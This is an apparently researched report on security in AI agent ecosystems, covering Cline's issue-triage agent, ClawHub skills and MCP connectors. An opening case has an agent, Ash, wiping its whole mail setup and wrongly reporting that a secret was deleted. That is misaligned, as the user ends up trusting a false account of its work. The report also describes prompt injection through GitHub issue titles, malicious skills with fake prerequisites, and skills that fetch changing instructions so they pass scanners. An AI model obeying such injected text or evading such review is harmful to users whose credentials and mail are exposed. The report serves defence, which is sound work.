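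In one case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no way to delete an individual email, so it offered to reset its whole mail setup, and did so once the researcher agreed. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

The agents also resisted some attacks. Ash rejected more than 14 variants of prompt injection, including commands hidden in images, and repeatedly refused to forge a sender's address. The study's website lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which requires only one example of each, and did not try to estimate how often agents fail.

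Steinberger objected that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents administrator rights and broad command access, and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He said they had since acknowledged disabling the guardrails, but that the headlines hadn't changed.

The complaint is partly fair. In the first version of the study, Shapira and colleagues disclosed that the agents had unrestricted command access, no limits on their tools and, in some cases, administrator rights. They did not mention that this departed from OpenClaw's defaults, and they referred to "realistic deployment settings" in the summary. In the revised version, they write that the access contrasted with the default settings, though they still call the settings realistic in the summary. They also concede that they had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations, under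 which untrusted people should not be able to reach an agent directly through a channel such as Discord.

Steinberger's argument about the sandbox is weaker, since OpenClaw's own policy in March confirmed that the sandbox was off by default. Administrator rights don't explain the leaked emails either, because an agent needs only access to a mailbox to leak its contents. Those leaks did depend on a stranger being able to chat with the agent, which OpenClaw's trust model rules out. But that rule does little to protect a mail agent, because any stranger can email it.

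### Cline's unanswered report

Cline is open source, but the company behind it has raised $32 million and could afford to hire someone to read security reports. The company had announced Cline's five-millionth installation by the time of the attack.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers began using an AI agent to sort GitHub issues, the public bug reports and requests that people post, so that maintainers would have fewer first replies to write. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that an attacker could put instructions in an issue's title and, after several further steps, steal the credentials for publishing Cline, which would let the attacker send a malicious update to millions of programmers.

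Khan, a security researcher, reported this to Cline and kept a record of what followed:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan files a private report on GitHub and emails Cline's security address |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer and gets no reply |
| 18 January | Khan messages the chief executive and gets no reply |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
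| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline begins removing the agent and replacing credentials |
| 10 February | Cline confirms the report; an anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working credentials |
| 11 February | Cline assures Khan that it has replaced all the publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program |

Cline admits in its *Postmortem* (2026) that it did not address the report until Khan went public, and that it then removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes. Cline told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

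When staff replaced the credentials, they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers download code packages. They checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page omitted the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

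Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later, about eight hours after it went up. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The researcher Henrik Plate told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its main service. The intruder could have used the same token to publish something far worse.

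Khan went public 39 days after the report, well short of the customary ninety. The theft had probably already happened, since Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's release process between 31 January and 3 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's publicly visible test material before Khan meant to reveal it. If so, the attacker got the idea from Khan's testing and had time to use it because Cline had not responded. Waiting the full ninety days, until April, would have left the vulnerable agent running.

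The case is also a warning to maintainers who hope to use AI to handle large numbers of reports. A triage agent has to read whatever strangers write, so it requires the same caution as an agent that reads email. Khan recommended letting Cline's agent read files and use a few necessary GitHub functions, but not run commands or edit code. He also advised that any release process with publishing credentials should not use temporary files that other automated jobs can alter.

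### What a one-person project can do

The invented mail agent at stage A has one developer and 3,000 users. The developer is unlikely to get twelve reports a day, and is more likely to miss the one good report that arrives in a busy month. The developer can avoid this without a security team, but most of the work has to happen before the report arrives.

Researchers first need a private way to reach the developer. GitHub has a feature for this, and an email address can be a backup. The curl project tried GitHub's feature for a month, then gave it up, partly because the team could not label reports or discuss them without the sender seeing. Those problems matter less to someone working alone. More seriously, GitHub sends the full text of each report by ordinary email, which could leak the flaw. Cline had both a private reporting page and a security address, but having these channels doesn't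 ensure that someone will see a report, so the developer should also send a test message now and then.

ClawSuite's *Security Policy*, written for an add-on to OpenClaw, fits on one screen. It gives an address for reports, promises a reply within 48 hours and sets a target of seven days for fixing critical problems. It also lists what software it covers and directs reports about OpenClaw itself to OpenClaw. The policy is only a promise, and a developer with a day job may not manage seven days. A realistic target of a month is more useful to a researcher than a week that the developer will miss, because the researcher can plan publication around it. A developer who goes on holiday can announce the dates, as the curl team did. Developers of products sold in the EU may also have a legal duty to report exploited flaws.

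The stated scope needs more thought for an agent than for most software. Our developer could admit that a malicious email may mislead the model, and name the limits that should still hold if it does. For instance, the agent might never write to a new address without the user's approval. Any way around that limit would count as a vulnerability, including one that starts with prompt injection. This keeps OpenClaw's distinction but gives users a limit that is on by default.

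The developer should also learn how to withdraw a release before needing to do so urgently. Deprecating a version on npm warns people but does not remove it. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* found that the bad version of Cline was still available after someone had flagged it. It is safer to publish a repaired version immediately, so that new users get it by default, and then deal with the old one.

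A developer whose publishing token has been stolen has to revoke it and then confirm that it no longer works. That check would have exposed Cline's mistake. Having no such token is better still. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from the project's own build process, so the developer doesn't need to store a long-lived key. Cline had set this up but left the old kind of token active, which let the attacker bypass it. Plate therefore advises maintainers to turn off publishing by token as well.

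None of these steps changes the copies people have already installed, but a mail agent that checks for a newer version at startup can at least alert its user to an urgent fix.

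## ClawHub: reviewing a store of agent skills

OpenClaw's maintainers can fix their own code, but they also run ClawHub, a store of add-on skills written by other people. ClawHub launched alongside OpenClaw, and by the end of May 2026 it listed more than 67,000 skills. A store's operator can check software before anyone installs it and remove it later, which is impossible for the many connectors that reach users without a store. ClawHub had almost no checks when it opened, and attackers began using it immediately.

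### What a publisher needed

In early February, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and a GitHub account at least a week old, according to Snyk (2026), which sells software security tools. Nobody reviewed the code, although an installed skill had all of the agent's permissions. It could also write to the agent's lasting memory, where a malicious instruction can remain after the owner deletes the skill.

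New skills rose from under 50 a day in mid-January to over 500 a day in early February. If reading one takes ten minutes, reading 500 takes 83 hours, which is a day's work for about ten people, and OpenClaw did not yet have any full-time employees.

### ClawHavoc

In early February the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent narrates Koi's post, but the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that the first 230 or so were discovered in the six days from 27 January.

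The skills looked like ordinary tools. Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube and 17 advertised as connecting the agent to Gmail and other Google services. Another 29 had names like "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own program. Each skill's instructions listed "prerequisites" to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside. On a Mac, the user had to paste a line into the Terminal that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

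ClawHavoc didn't exploit any flaw in OpenClaw, and it hardly needed AI. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub and found a fake prerequisite in 607 of them (86 percent). It describes the main pattern as conventional malware delivered through an agent. The agent does make the malware somewhat harder to notice, because a skill runs while the agent is working on a task. Taking a password can look like logging in, and running a strange command can look like setting up a helper program.

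A few of the skills Koi found outside the campaign used less conventional methods. Two contained working code for searching a betting site, with a back door around line 180 that opened when the user ran a search. A fake weather tool read OpenClaw's settings file and sent the keys in it to an outside address.

### Malicious and merely risky

Koi kept scanning as the store grew, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. That was more than double its earlier count, though the share of skills that were malicious had fallen by about a third. Other audits from the store's early months produced quite different figures. One of them, *ClawdPwned*, checked skills against a standard list of risks for language-model software.

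| Audit | Skills examined | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 malicious | 7.7% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 534 with a critical problem | 13.4% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 1,467 with any problem | 36.8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 likely malicious | 1.9% |

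The estimates differ mostly because the studies count different things. Snyk's study, ToxicSkills, counts a skill as having a problem if its author left a key in the text by mistake, or if it reads web pages that a stranger could have written. Nearly 18 percent of ClawHub's skills read such pages, often because that was their whole purpose. These skills are risky in the same way as our invented mail agent, though their authors may be honest. Snyk's headline blurs the difference between risky and malicious skills by reporting "prompt injection in 36%" and 1,467 "malicious payloads". The study found prompt injection in 2.6 percent of ClawHub's skills, and Snyk's staff confirmed 76 malicious ones.

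Much of the remaining gap between Koi's 341 and Snyk's 76 in the same week is probably because Snyk counted only cases that a person had confirmed and drew some of its sample from another store, skills.sh. Neither total is a good measure of the number of attackers. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, so the counts largely reflect how many skills a few people published. They also don't show how many users lost anything.

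### The first filter

OpenClaw responded quickly. By 9 February, it was sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about seventy antivirus programs (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). VirusTotal also used a language model to read each skill's whole package and summarise what the code did. ClawHub automatically approved skills the model judged benign, attached warnings to those it judged suspicious, and blocked downloads of those it judged malicious. It repeated the scans daily.

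OpenClaw told users that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a skill that gives an agent harmful instructions in ordinary language contains no virus to detect. Within days, attackers found a simpler way around the scans. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills from two accounts that contained no malicious code and scanned clean. The skills told users to install a tool called OpenClawCLI from a polished website that hosted the malware. The website's hosting company took it offline by 9 February, without any involvement from ClawHub's scanners.

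Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied the store from February to May, when ClawHub used VirusTotal and an early version of its own reviewer. It found five malicious skills that the review had not blocked. Two led to password-stealing programs, one got past the scanners because of its size, and two used the agent in financial schemes that made money for the publisher. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five cases don't show how often the review failed, but the two password stealers appeared in mid-May with the same kind of fake prerequisite that Koi had described in February, and a review should have recognised it by then.

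### The review since June

On 1 June OpenClaw announced a new review, built with the chip company NVIDIA. According to OpenClaw, every new version of a skill goes through it:

1. Static analysis searches the code and text for suspicious patterns without running anything. Examples are commands that delete files and code that reads stored keys.
2. VirusTotal checks the files for known malware and looks up the reputation of web addresses.
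3. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model. It looks for hidden instructions, excessive powers, and differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. Its findings are advice and do not block a skill by themselves.
4. A language model makes the decision, in a step called ClawScan. It receives the three sets of results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.
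5. ClawHub issues a Skill Card, which records who published the skill, what it can do and what ClawScan found.

A sixth step, signing, was still a proposal in May. A digital signature would let a user's computer confirm that nobody had altered the package since ClawHub approved it.

OpenClaw says a skill must pass this review before publication. The review may be less strict than that, since ClawHub has a "Pending" label for skills whose audits have not finished, and in May some skills had a verdict without any result from VirusTotal. OpenClaw has since added Tencent's scanner to the review, according to its blog. In July the foundation offered OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) as free software, so a developer working alone can now run several of the scanners before publishing anything.

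### What 67,453 verdicts contain

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the verdicts and scanner results, as of 31 May, for the latest public version of each of 67,453 skills. Each scanner's column below shows how many skills it flagged.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 1,847 | 1,355 | 13,633 | 26,470 |
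| Suspicious | 25,504 | 3,228 | 3,053 | 19,209 | 5,333 |
| Malicious | 206 | 150 | 26 | 14 | 50 |

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills, though the team had expected substantial overlap. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9 percent had only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69 percent of those scanned. VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills, compared with the roughly 2,500 expected if each had flagged the same number of skills at random.

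The 81.9 percent figure is a little misleading, however, because SkillSpector flagged almost half the store. Any scanner that flags so many skills will usually be the only one to flag them, and SkillSpector accounts for about nine in ten of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

If ClawHub relied on VirusTotal alone and blocked every skill it flagged, it would stop 150 of the 206 malicious skills, but it would also block 5,075 that ClawScan did not consider malicious. Using SkillSpector alone, it would block 32,856 skills, including 19,209 suspicious ones, but only 14 of the malicious ones. Blocking every skill flagged by any of the three scanners would stop 156 malicious skills, six more than VirusTotal alone, and would remove more than half of the store's skills.

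SkillSpector mostly measures how much power a skill has, so it is still useful despite its poor results here. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, and a clean verdict. The skill does what it openly says it does, but a user might still want to know before installing it that it uses their login. VirusTotal provides little information about a skill that contains no malware but requests far more access than it needs.

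Of the 206 skills judged malicious, 50 were not flagged by any scanner. ClawScan based those 50 verdicts on the skills' origin, descriptions and moderation history. Some of the 206 may also not be malware in the usual sense. Koc and colleagues describe a browser tool that got a malicious verdict because it openly promotes ways around the tests that websites use to keep bots out. The tool might not harm the person who installs it.

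All of these comparisons depend on ClawScan being right. The labels come from the language model the store uses, which was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 99.6 percent of cases, and the published data include no human judgments to check them against. VirusTotal's 56 "misses" are only disagreements with that model. The model also saw VirusTotal's results before deciding, which probably makes VirusTotal look better than it is. A malicious skill that the model failed to detect would appear in the table as clean. The authors all work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the store, or for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They are candid about the labels and decline to estimate how common malicious skills are. The 0.3 percent with a malicious verdict is therefore not evidence that attacks have declined since Koi's audits, especially as the store had deleted many malicious skills in the meantime.

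*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), an outside study from Monash University in Australia, also found that scanners disagree, with three of them differing on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered, or 38 percent. User feedback offers little help, since 78 percent of skills had neither a star nor a comment.

### Honest authors

More than a third of the store's skills had a suspicious verdict in May. Koc and colleagues stress that this means "review before trusting" and is not an accusation. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the store's "Review" label likewise means that users should read the findings before installing and that the skill may still be legitimate. But OpenClaw's many users who aren't programmers will struggle to judge the findings. If a third of the skills they look at have a warning, they are likely to stop reading the warnings.

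In the meantime, the honest author loses users. If our invented mail agent were offered as a skill, SkillSpector would probably flag it for reading private mail and sending messages, which is its intended purpose. ClawScan can allow for this. SkillSpector's warning about data leaving the computer appears on more clean skills than suspicious ones, because many useful skills send data somewhere. Even a known OpenClaw maintainer's skill, which controls a Roku television box, got a suspicious verdict because it could also take commands through Telegram, without making this clear or properly controlling who could send them. That warning seems fair, even though the author meant no harm.

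Adding scanners can increase false alarms. Zorz (2026), in *AI-Infra-Guard*, reports that Tencent's scanner flags up to 18.67 percent of clean skills. At that rate, it would raise about 7,800 false alarms on the 41,743 skills that ClawScan rated clean. That would be tolerable if a model weighed the flags against other evidence, but not if each flag blocked a skill.

An author whose skill is judged malicious can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload a new version, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Owners can also ask for a new scan, and people who have lost their accounts can use an appeal form. In serious cases, ClawHub may hide the publisher's later releases until someone reviews the problem. OpenClaw says it has also banned publishers automatically when VirusTotal found known malware. Bans need stronger evidence than a VirusTotal flag, because VirusTotal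 flagged 1,847 skills that ClawScan rated clean.

A review can make software harder to inspect, as happened with a skill called Clawsy. Its developer, iret77, complained that ClawHub still labelled it suspicious, and suggested that install scripts in earlier versions were to blame. The new version contained no code. In response to the flag, iret77 had moved the scripts to GitHub, and the skill's instructions now told users to download and run them from there. Nothing suggests that Clawsy is malicious, but the attackers with the fake OpenClawCLI website used the same arrangement, and it left ClawHub's scanners with less to examine.

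### Changes, downloads and plain language

A review before publication works best on harmful code inside the package. It can catch known malware, and a model can flag a weather tool that reads a file full of keys. ClawHub reviews each version, so the review can also catch harmful code that an author adds later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers have done this, copying existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials.

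The review is much weaker when the skill stays the same but something it links to changes. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that a skill can tell an agent to fetch the rest of its instructions from a web address. The page may be harmless when the scanner checks it but harmful when the agent fetches it. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a security firm's test of this method with a harmless skill, which passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reportedly reached 26,000 agents. Daily scans of the package don't help, because the package hasn't changed. Snyk found that 2.9 percent of ClawHub's skills fetched and ran outside content in this way. Programs that a skill tells the user to download pose the same problem, because their publisher can replace them at any time.

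Plain-language instructions are also hard to review because the same instruction, such as "Send a copy of the notes to this address", can be a feature in one skill and theft in another. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) gives the example of a malicious instruction disguised as a validation step. A language model can judge such instructions better than a virus scanner because it can compare them with the skill's stated purpose. But the model is itself exposed to prompt injection, since it reads text from strangers, some of whom will write to influence the review. Koc and colleagues consider the most accurate test to be running each skill in a sandbox and watching what it does. This is expensive with thousands of new versions a day, and it would still miss later changes to a page the skill links to.

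### Removal, identity and permissions

Since some malicious skills will pass any review, ClawHub also needs ways to limit the damage. It can remove a skill quickly once someone reports it, as it did with the five that Unit 42 reported. Removal stops new installations but leaves the skill, and anything it has installed, on computers that already have it. (Liability law determines whether a store's operator owes those users compensation.) OpenSourceMalware found that in February, skills deleted from ClawHub remained in the store's public backup on GitHub, which other people were copying, and that OpenClaw had left them there despite several warnings.

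Verifying publishers' identities would help against bulk attacks. If two accounts publish most of the malware, banning them removes most of it, but the ban does little lasting good if the same people can return with week-old accounts. Stricter checks on new publishers would make returning harder, but they would also burden hobbyists, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous. ClawHub could therefore require these checks only for skills that handle credentials or ask users to install other programs.

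ClawHub also needs to protect official names. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news item, reports that in June the security company Manifold Security found 23 skills from outsiders whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/", as if they were official. There was no evidence of malicious code in them, and ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed all 23 within days. Signing skills would make such impersonation even harder, but it would not prove that a publisher is honest.

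Limits on permissions work even if nobody has recognised the skill as malicious. *ClawdPwned* proposes that each skill declare the permissions it needs and receive only the secrets its job requires, and that the user confirm individual actions. Under such limits, the fake weather tool could not have read the keys in OpenClaw's settings. The declarations would have to be quite specific. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged access in 85 percent of the skills they could read, so users would learn almost nothing from a permission to "use files".

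Strict permissions would not have protected a ClawHavoc victim who pasted the line into the Terminal, because the malware then ran outside the agent. Preventing that requires a rule about outside downloads. ClawHub could refuse any skill that tells people to run a program ClawHub has not examined. It could also require authors to include a digital fingerprint of each permitted download, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed. Clawsy could comply by listing the fingerprint of its install script. Most of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* could not comply unless their developers submitted the malware for inspection.

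## MCP servers: thousands of small connectors with no common gate

OpenClaw's maintainers can review a skill before ClawHub offers it, but there is no equivalent reviewer for the connectors called MCP servers. These servers are programs that answer an agent's requests, and they often run on the user's own laptop. Anthropic released the underlying standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and anyone can write a server for it and publish it without permission. Developers have published tens of thousands, so connectors provide the best evidence on the many agent tools that each have few users.

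### Four routes to the user

A connector can reach its user in several ways:

- The developer puts the source code on a code host such as GitHub, and the user downloads and starts it.
- The developer uploads a package to a registry such as npm or PyPI. A single typed command then downloads and starts it.
- A directory, which is a website for finding connectors, lists it and links to the code or package. Several large directories accept entries from anyone.
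- The developer keeps the connector running on a rented machine and publishes its web address, which the user adds to their agent.

As Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design*, a connector on the user's machine runs under the user's identity and can access the user's files. A remote connector can't read the user's disk, but its developer receives whatever the agent sends, which can include a token for the user's account. The developer of a remote mail connector might therefore hold every user's credentials, unlike the developer of our self-hosted mail agent, who holds none.

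Each route works without the others, so a connector refused on one can still reach users through another. A directory can reject it while the package stays on npm. If npm removes the package, the code may still be on GitHub, and a remote connector doesn't need to be on either. In March 2025, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) listed a dozen collections of connectors, run by different companies and individuals. The largest had 4,774 entries, and Anthropic's had 320.

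The number of entries overstates the number of useful connectors. Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from directories and package registries in the summer of 2025 (*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, 2025). Guo, Hao and colleagues searched six directories and judged more than half of the listed projects invalid or of little value (*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, 2025).

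### Why the results range from 7 to 92 percent

Estimates of how many connectors are insecure differ even more than the audits of ClawHub did. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis to search source code for known kinds of mistake. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) did the same for the official MCP registry, the protocol's public list of servers. Padilla tested servers running on the internet.

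| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 open-source servers, March 2025 | Static analysis | 7.2% had a vulnerability |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers, January 2026 | Static analysis with up to three programs | 86.0% had a weakness |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry, August 2026 | Static analysis, with a sample checked by hand | 11.1% had a serious problem, or about 7.6% after correction |
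| Padilla | 414 servers on the internet, July 2026 | Live tests | 91.8% had no OAuth login |

Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers, the number usually quoted for their study. They analysed only the 583 with at least ten stars, to exclude toy projects. A general-purpose scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 of them. The most common was a credential left in the code, which affected 3.6 percent of servers. Some of these credentials were keys that would let a stranger use OpenAI's or Google's models at the owner's expense.

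A ten-star minimum excludes most servers. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star, and 7,156 had none. Kumar and colleagues required more than 100 stars and included only Python projects. Their results and those of Hasan and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about a connector that a hobbyist wrote for a few friends.

The 86 percent figure also depends on a much broader definition of a problem. Kumar and colleagues counted a server if their programs found a match in it for any of 51 classes of weakness, and they give no false-alarm rate for the 15,962 matches. Missing authorisation checks made up 30 percent of the matches. A missing check is serious in a server that anyone on the internet can reach, but a connector that only answers programs on the user's own machine often needs no separate login.

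Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 165 (56 percent) correct. For command injection, in which a stranger's input runs as a system command, only 7 of 42 were correct. Adjusting for false alarms lowered the share of servers with a serious problem from 11.1 to about 7.6 percent. Most of those servers had settings, such as a disabled login, that exposed them to a network without proper protection. The adjusted figure is rough, because one person did all the checking and the scanner read at most 40 files per project. Its closeness to the 7.2 percent from Hasan and colleagues is a coincidence, since the two studies mostly counted different faults.

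AI reviewers raise many false alarms too. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent scanned 19,000 servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. After a second agent removed the obvious errors, the researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 remaining flags to a different model, which upheld 438 (19 percent).

### Servers that anyone can use

Padilla searched eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed that 640 servers were running and tested 414 of them. Of those 414, 380 had no OAuth login, though some used another kind of key. Padilla left out servers that required a login before answering at all, so the count misses many of the best-protected ones. Padilla reports that *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had already found that most of 7,973 servers lacked OAuth.

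A more useful figure comes from Padilla's scan of 21 July, in which 106 of 464 servers (23 percent) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Some may have had little to protect, for example if they only searched public documents.

Tools that run system commands are more worrying. Padilla counted 687 of them across the 640 servers, all available without a credential. A stranger who found one could take over the machine it runs on and any user data and tokens that pass through. The count relies on how servers describe their tools, and Padilla did not try to take over any machine. One server can offer many such tools, and the 687 probably belonged to a much smaller number of servers. In any single scan, Padilla rated at most 41 servers critical, the rating for servers that let strangers run commands.

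### What code scans and live tests miss

Static analysis can't show how people run a program. An owner may have put a login in front of a server whose code has none, or turned off one that the code includes. Static analysis also requires the code, which Kraishan could get for only two thirds of the registry. And it can overlook a connector that works as designed but has too much access. Hasan and colleagues noticed during installation that a connector for Apple's Notes app required access to the whole disk, which their specialised scanner had not flagged.

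A live test can prove that an attack works. Padilla sent a doctored query to a document-search connector and got a much larger response than normal, which showed that the query had reached the database as a command. The maintainer has since released a fix. But Padilla could only test servers that strangers can reach, which excludes every connector on a user's own machine. Padilla thinks those may be the majority. A live test from outside also can't reveal what a server does with someone's data after it returns a normal answer.

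Different methods give different rates even for a single threat, such as tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions in a tool's description. Hasan and colleagues found signs of it in 4 of the 73 servers they managed to scan for it (5.5 percent). Padilla's automated tests reported it on 47 of 414 servers (11 percent). Kraishan found no cases in 14,353 servers, but searched only for openly worded instructions. Chen, An and colleagues warn in *Rethinking MCP Security* (2026) that researchers have relied on scanners whose reliability is unclear.

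### Hobbyists and companies

None of these studies cleanly separates hobby projects from company products, though Hasan and colleagues come closest. Their sample included 61 "official" servers, which organisations maintain for their own platforms, and the general-purpose scanner found no vulnerabilities in any of them. If official servers had the same 7.2 percent rate as the whole sample, the chance of finding none would be only about 1 percent. But the other 522 servers were not all hobby projects. One of the five with the most vulnerabilities came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

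Verified status and stars are poor substitutes for knowing who wrote a server's code and how carefully. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, which covers 9,695 servers, reports that verified servers averaged nearly as many security issues as unverified ones. Stars help only slightly. In Kraishan's data, 7.5 percent of the most popular tenth of servers had a serious finding, compared with 18.6 percent of the second-least popular tenth, but there was no steady trend in between.

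### postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service companies use to send email, had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. On 15 September 2025, someone with the npm username phanpak published a package there under the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi Security reports that the publisher had copied Postmark's code, and that the package worked as promised for its first fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added a line of code that secretly copied every email an agent sent through the connector, including any invoices or internal memos, to an address that Koi linked to the publisher.

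The agent had no sign that anything was wrong, because it requested an email and the email went out. A vulnerability scan could easily miss the line too, since adding a hidden recipient is a normal function of email software. Koi's product flagged the package for a change in its behaviour between versions. An identity check might not have helped either, since according to Koi the publisher used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

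Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess. Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week and active use by a fifth of the downloaders, each in a separate organisation. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and the number of people who had emails stolen is unknown.

The harmless versions of postmark-mcp lasted about two days, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. Users can hardly have learned to trust the publisher in that time. They more likely trusted the name of Postmark, which has stated that it had nothing to do with the package. Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, which is possible but is not what happened here.

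The case still shows why trust in one version does not cover the next. Someone who read every line of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing malicious, and the publisher needed to add only one line to change that. Users can protect themselves by pinning a connector, which means setting their software to keep using one exact version. But pinning also keeps out security fixes, so they have to review each update or trust someone else to do it. Users cannot pin a remote connector, because the developer can change its code at any time without sending them anything.

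### What the official registry checks

When the official registry opened in September 2025, publishers could use a name based on a GitHub account or web domain only after logging in to that account or proving they controlled that domain. This makes it harder to pose as a company like Postmark, but it only confirms who controls a name.

The registry lists MCP servers, but their code stays on GitHub, npm, PyPI or the developer's own machine, and checking it is left to whoever hosts it. The entry for each version can give a description, the packages to install, any remote addresses and the publication time. Kraishan writes that signing, proof of a package's origin and automated malware review are largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

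The registry also does not record a connector's tools, so a calendar connector could gain a tool that sends email without any change to its entry.

Even the details that the registry does record change often. Kraishan compared versions of 8,900 servers that had more than one, and found that 51 percent had changed their description, packages or addresses. Of these servers, 370 had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a move from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify existing users. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a user's review could be out of date on the day of installation.

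Kraishan proposes that the registry record tool definitions and that users have to agree again when a remote address moves to a new host. In the meantime, agent software could remember the host and the package's digital fingerprint from the first installation and alert the user if either changes. Connectors change often, so many of these alerts would probably be for harmless changes.

### When the developer has gone

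In the official registry, 2,548 entries (12 percent) pointed to code repositories that Kraishan could no longer find. Running servers disappear faster. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6 percent) were gone three days later. Padilla's explanations include short-lived test servers, restarts and laptops that had gone offline, so developers had not necessarily abandoned the missing servers.

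An abandoned connector on the user's own machine may keep working for years with flaws that nobody will fix, whereas the user at least notices when a remote connector stops working.

Padilla had 68 vulnerabilities to report and found that most of the developers were individuals, many without a security contact. Some fixed the flaw within a day, while others did not answer for weeks. Some had abandoned their code, though it was still running on a public server. If a project had no private channel for reports, Padilla posted an issue on its repository, which can alert attackers as well as the developer.

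The publisher of postmark-mcp did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept sending mail to the hidden address, so others had to warn users. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public database entry that scanning programs can read, followed on 26 September.

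These warnings reached people who followed security news or ran a scanner. Postmark was in the best position to find other affected users, because the copied emails had passed through its service. If it still had the records, it could have identified the senders by searching for the hidden address. A company whose service a connector uses may be able to find and warn affected customers even if the developer has vanished.

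The agent software on the user's machine could reach even more people, because it has a list of the connectors installed there. It could compare that list with OSV every day and block a malicious version until the user decides what to do. It could also alert the user when a connector's repository has disappeared. A long gap since the last update is a weaker sign, because Kraishan found no reliable difference in serious problems between projects updated in the previous 180 days and those last updated earlier. None of these checks would detect an unreported flaw, and a connector with one star may never have had a reviewer.

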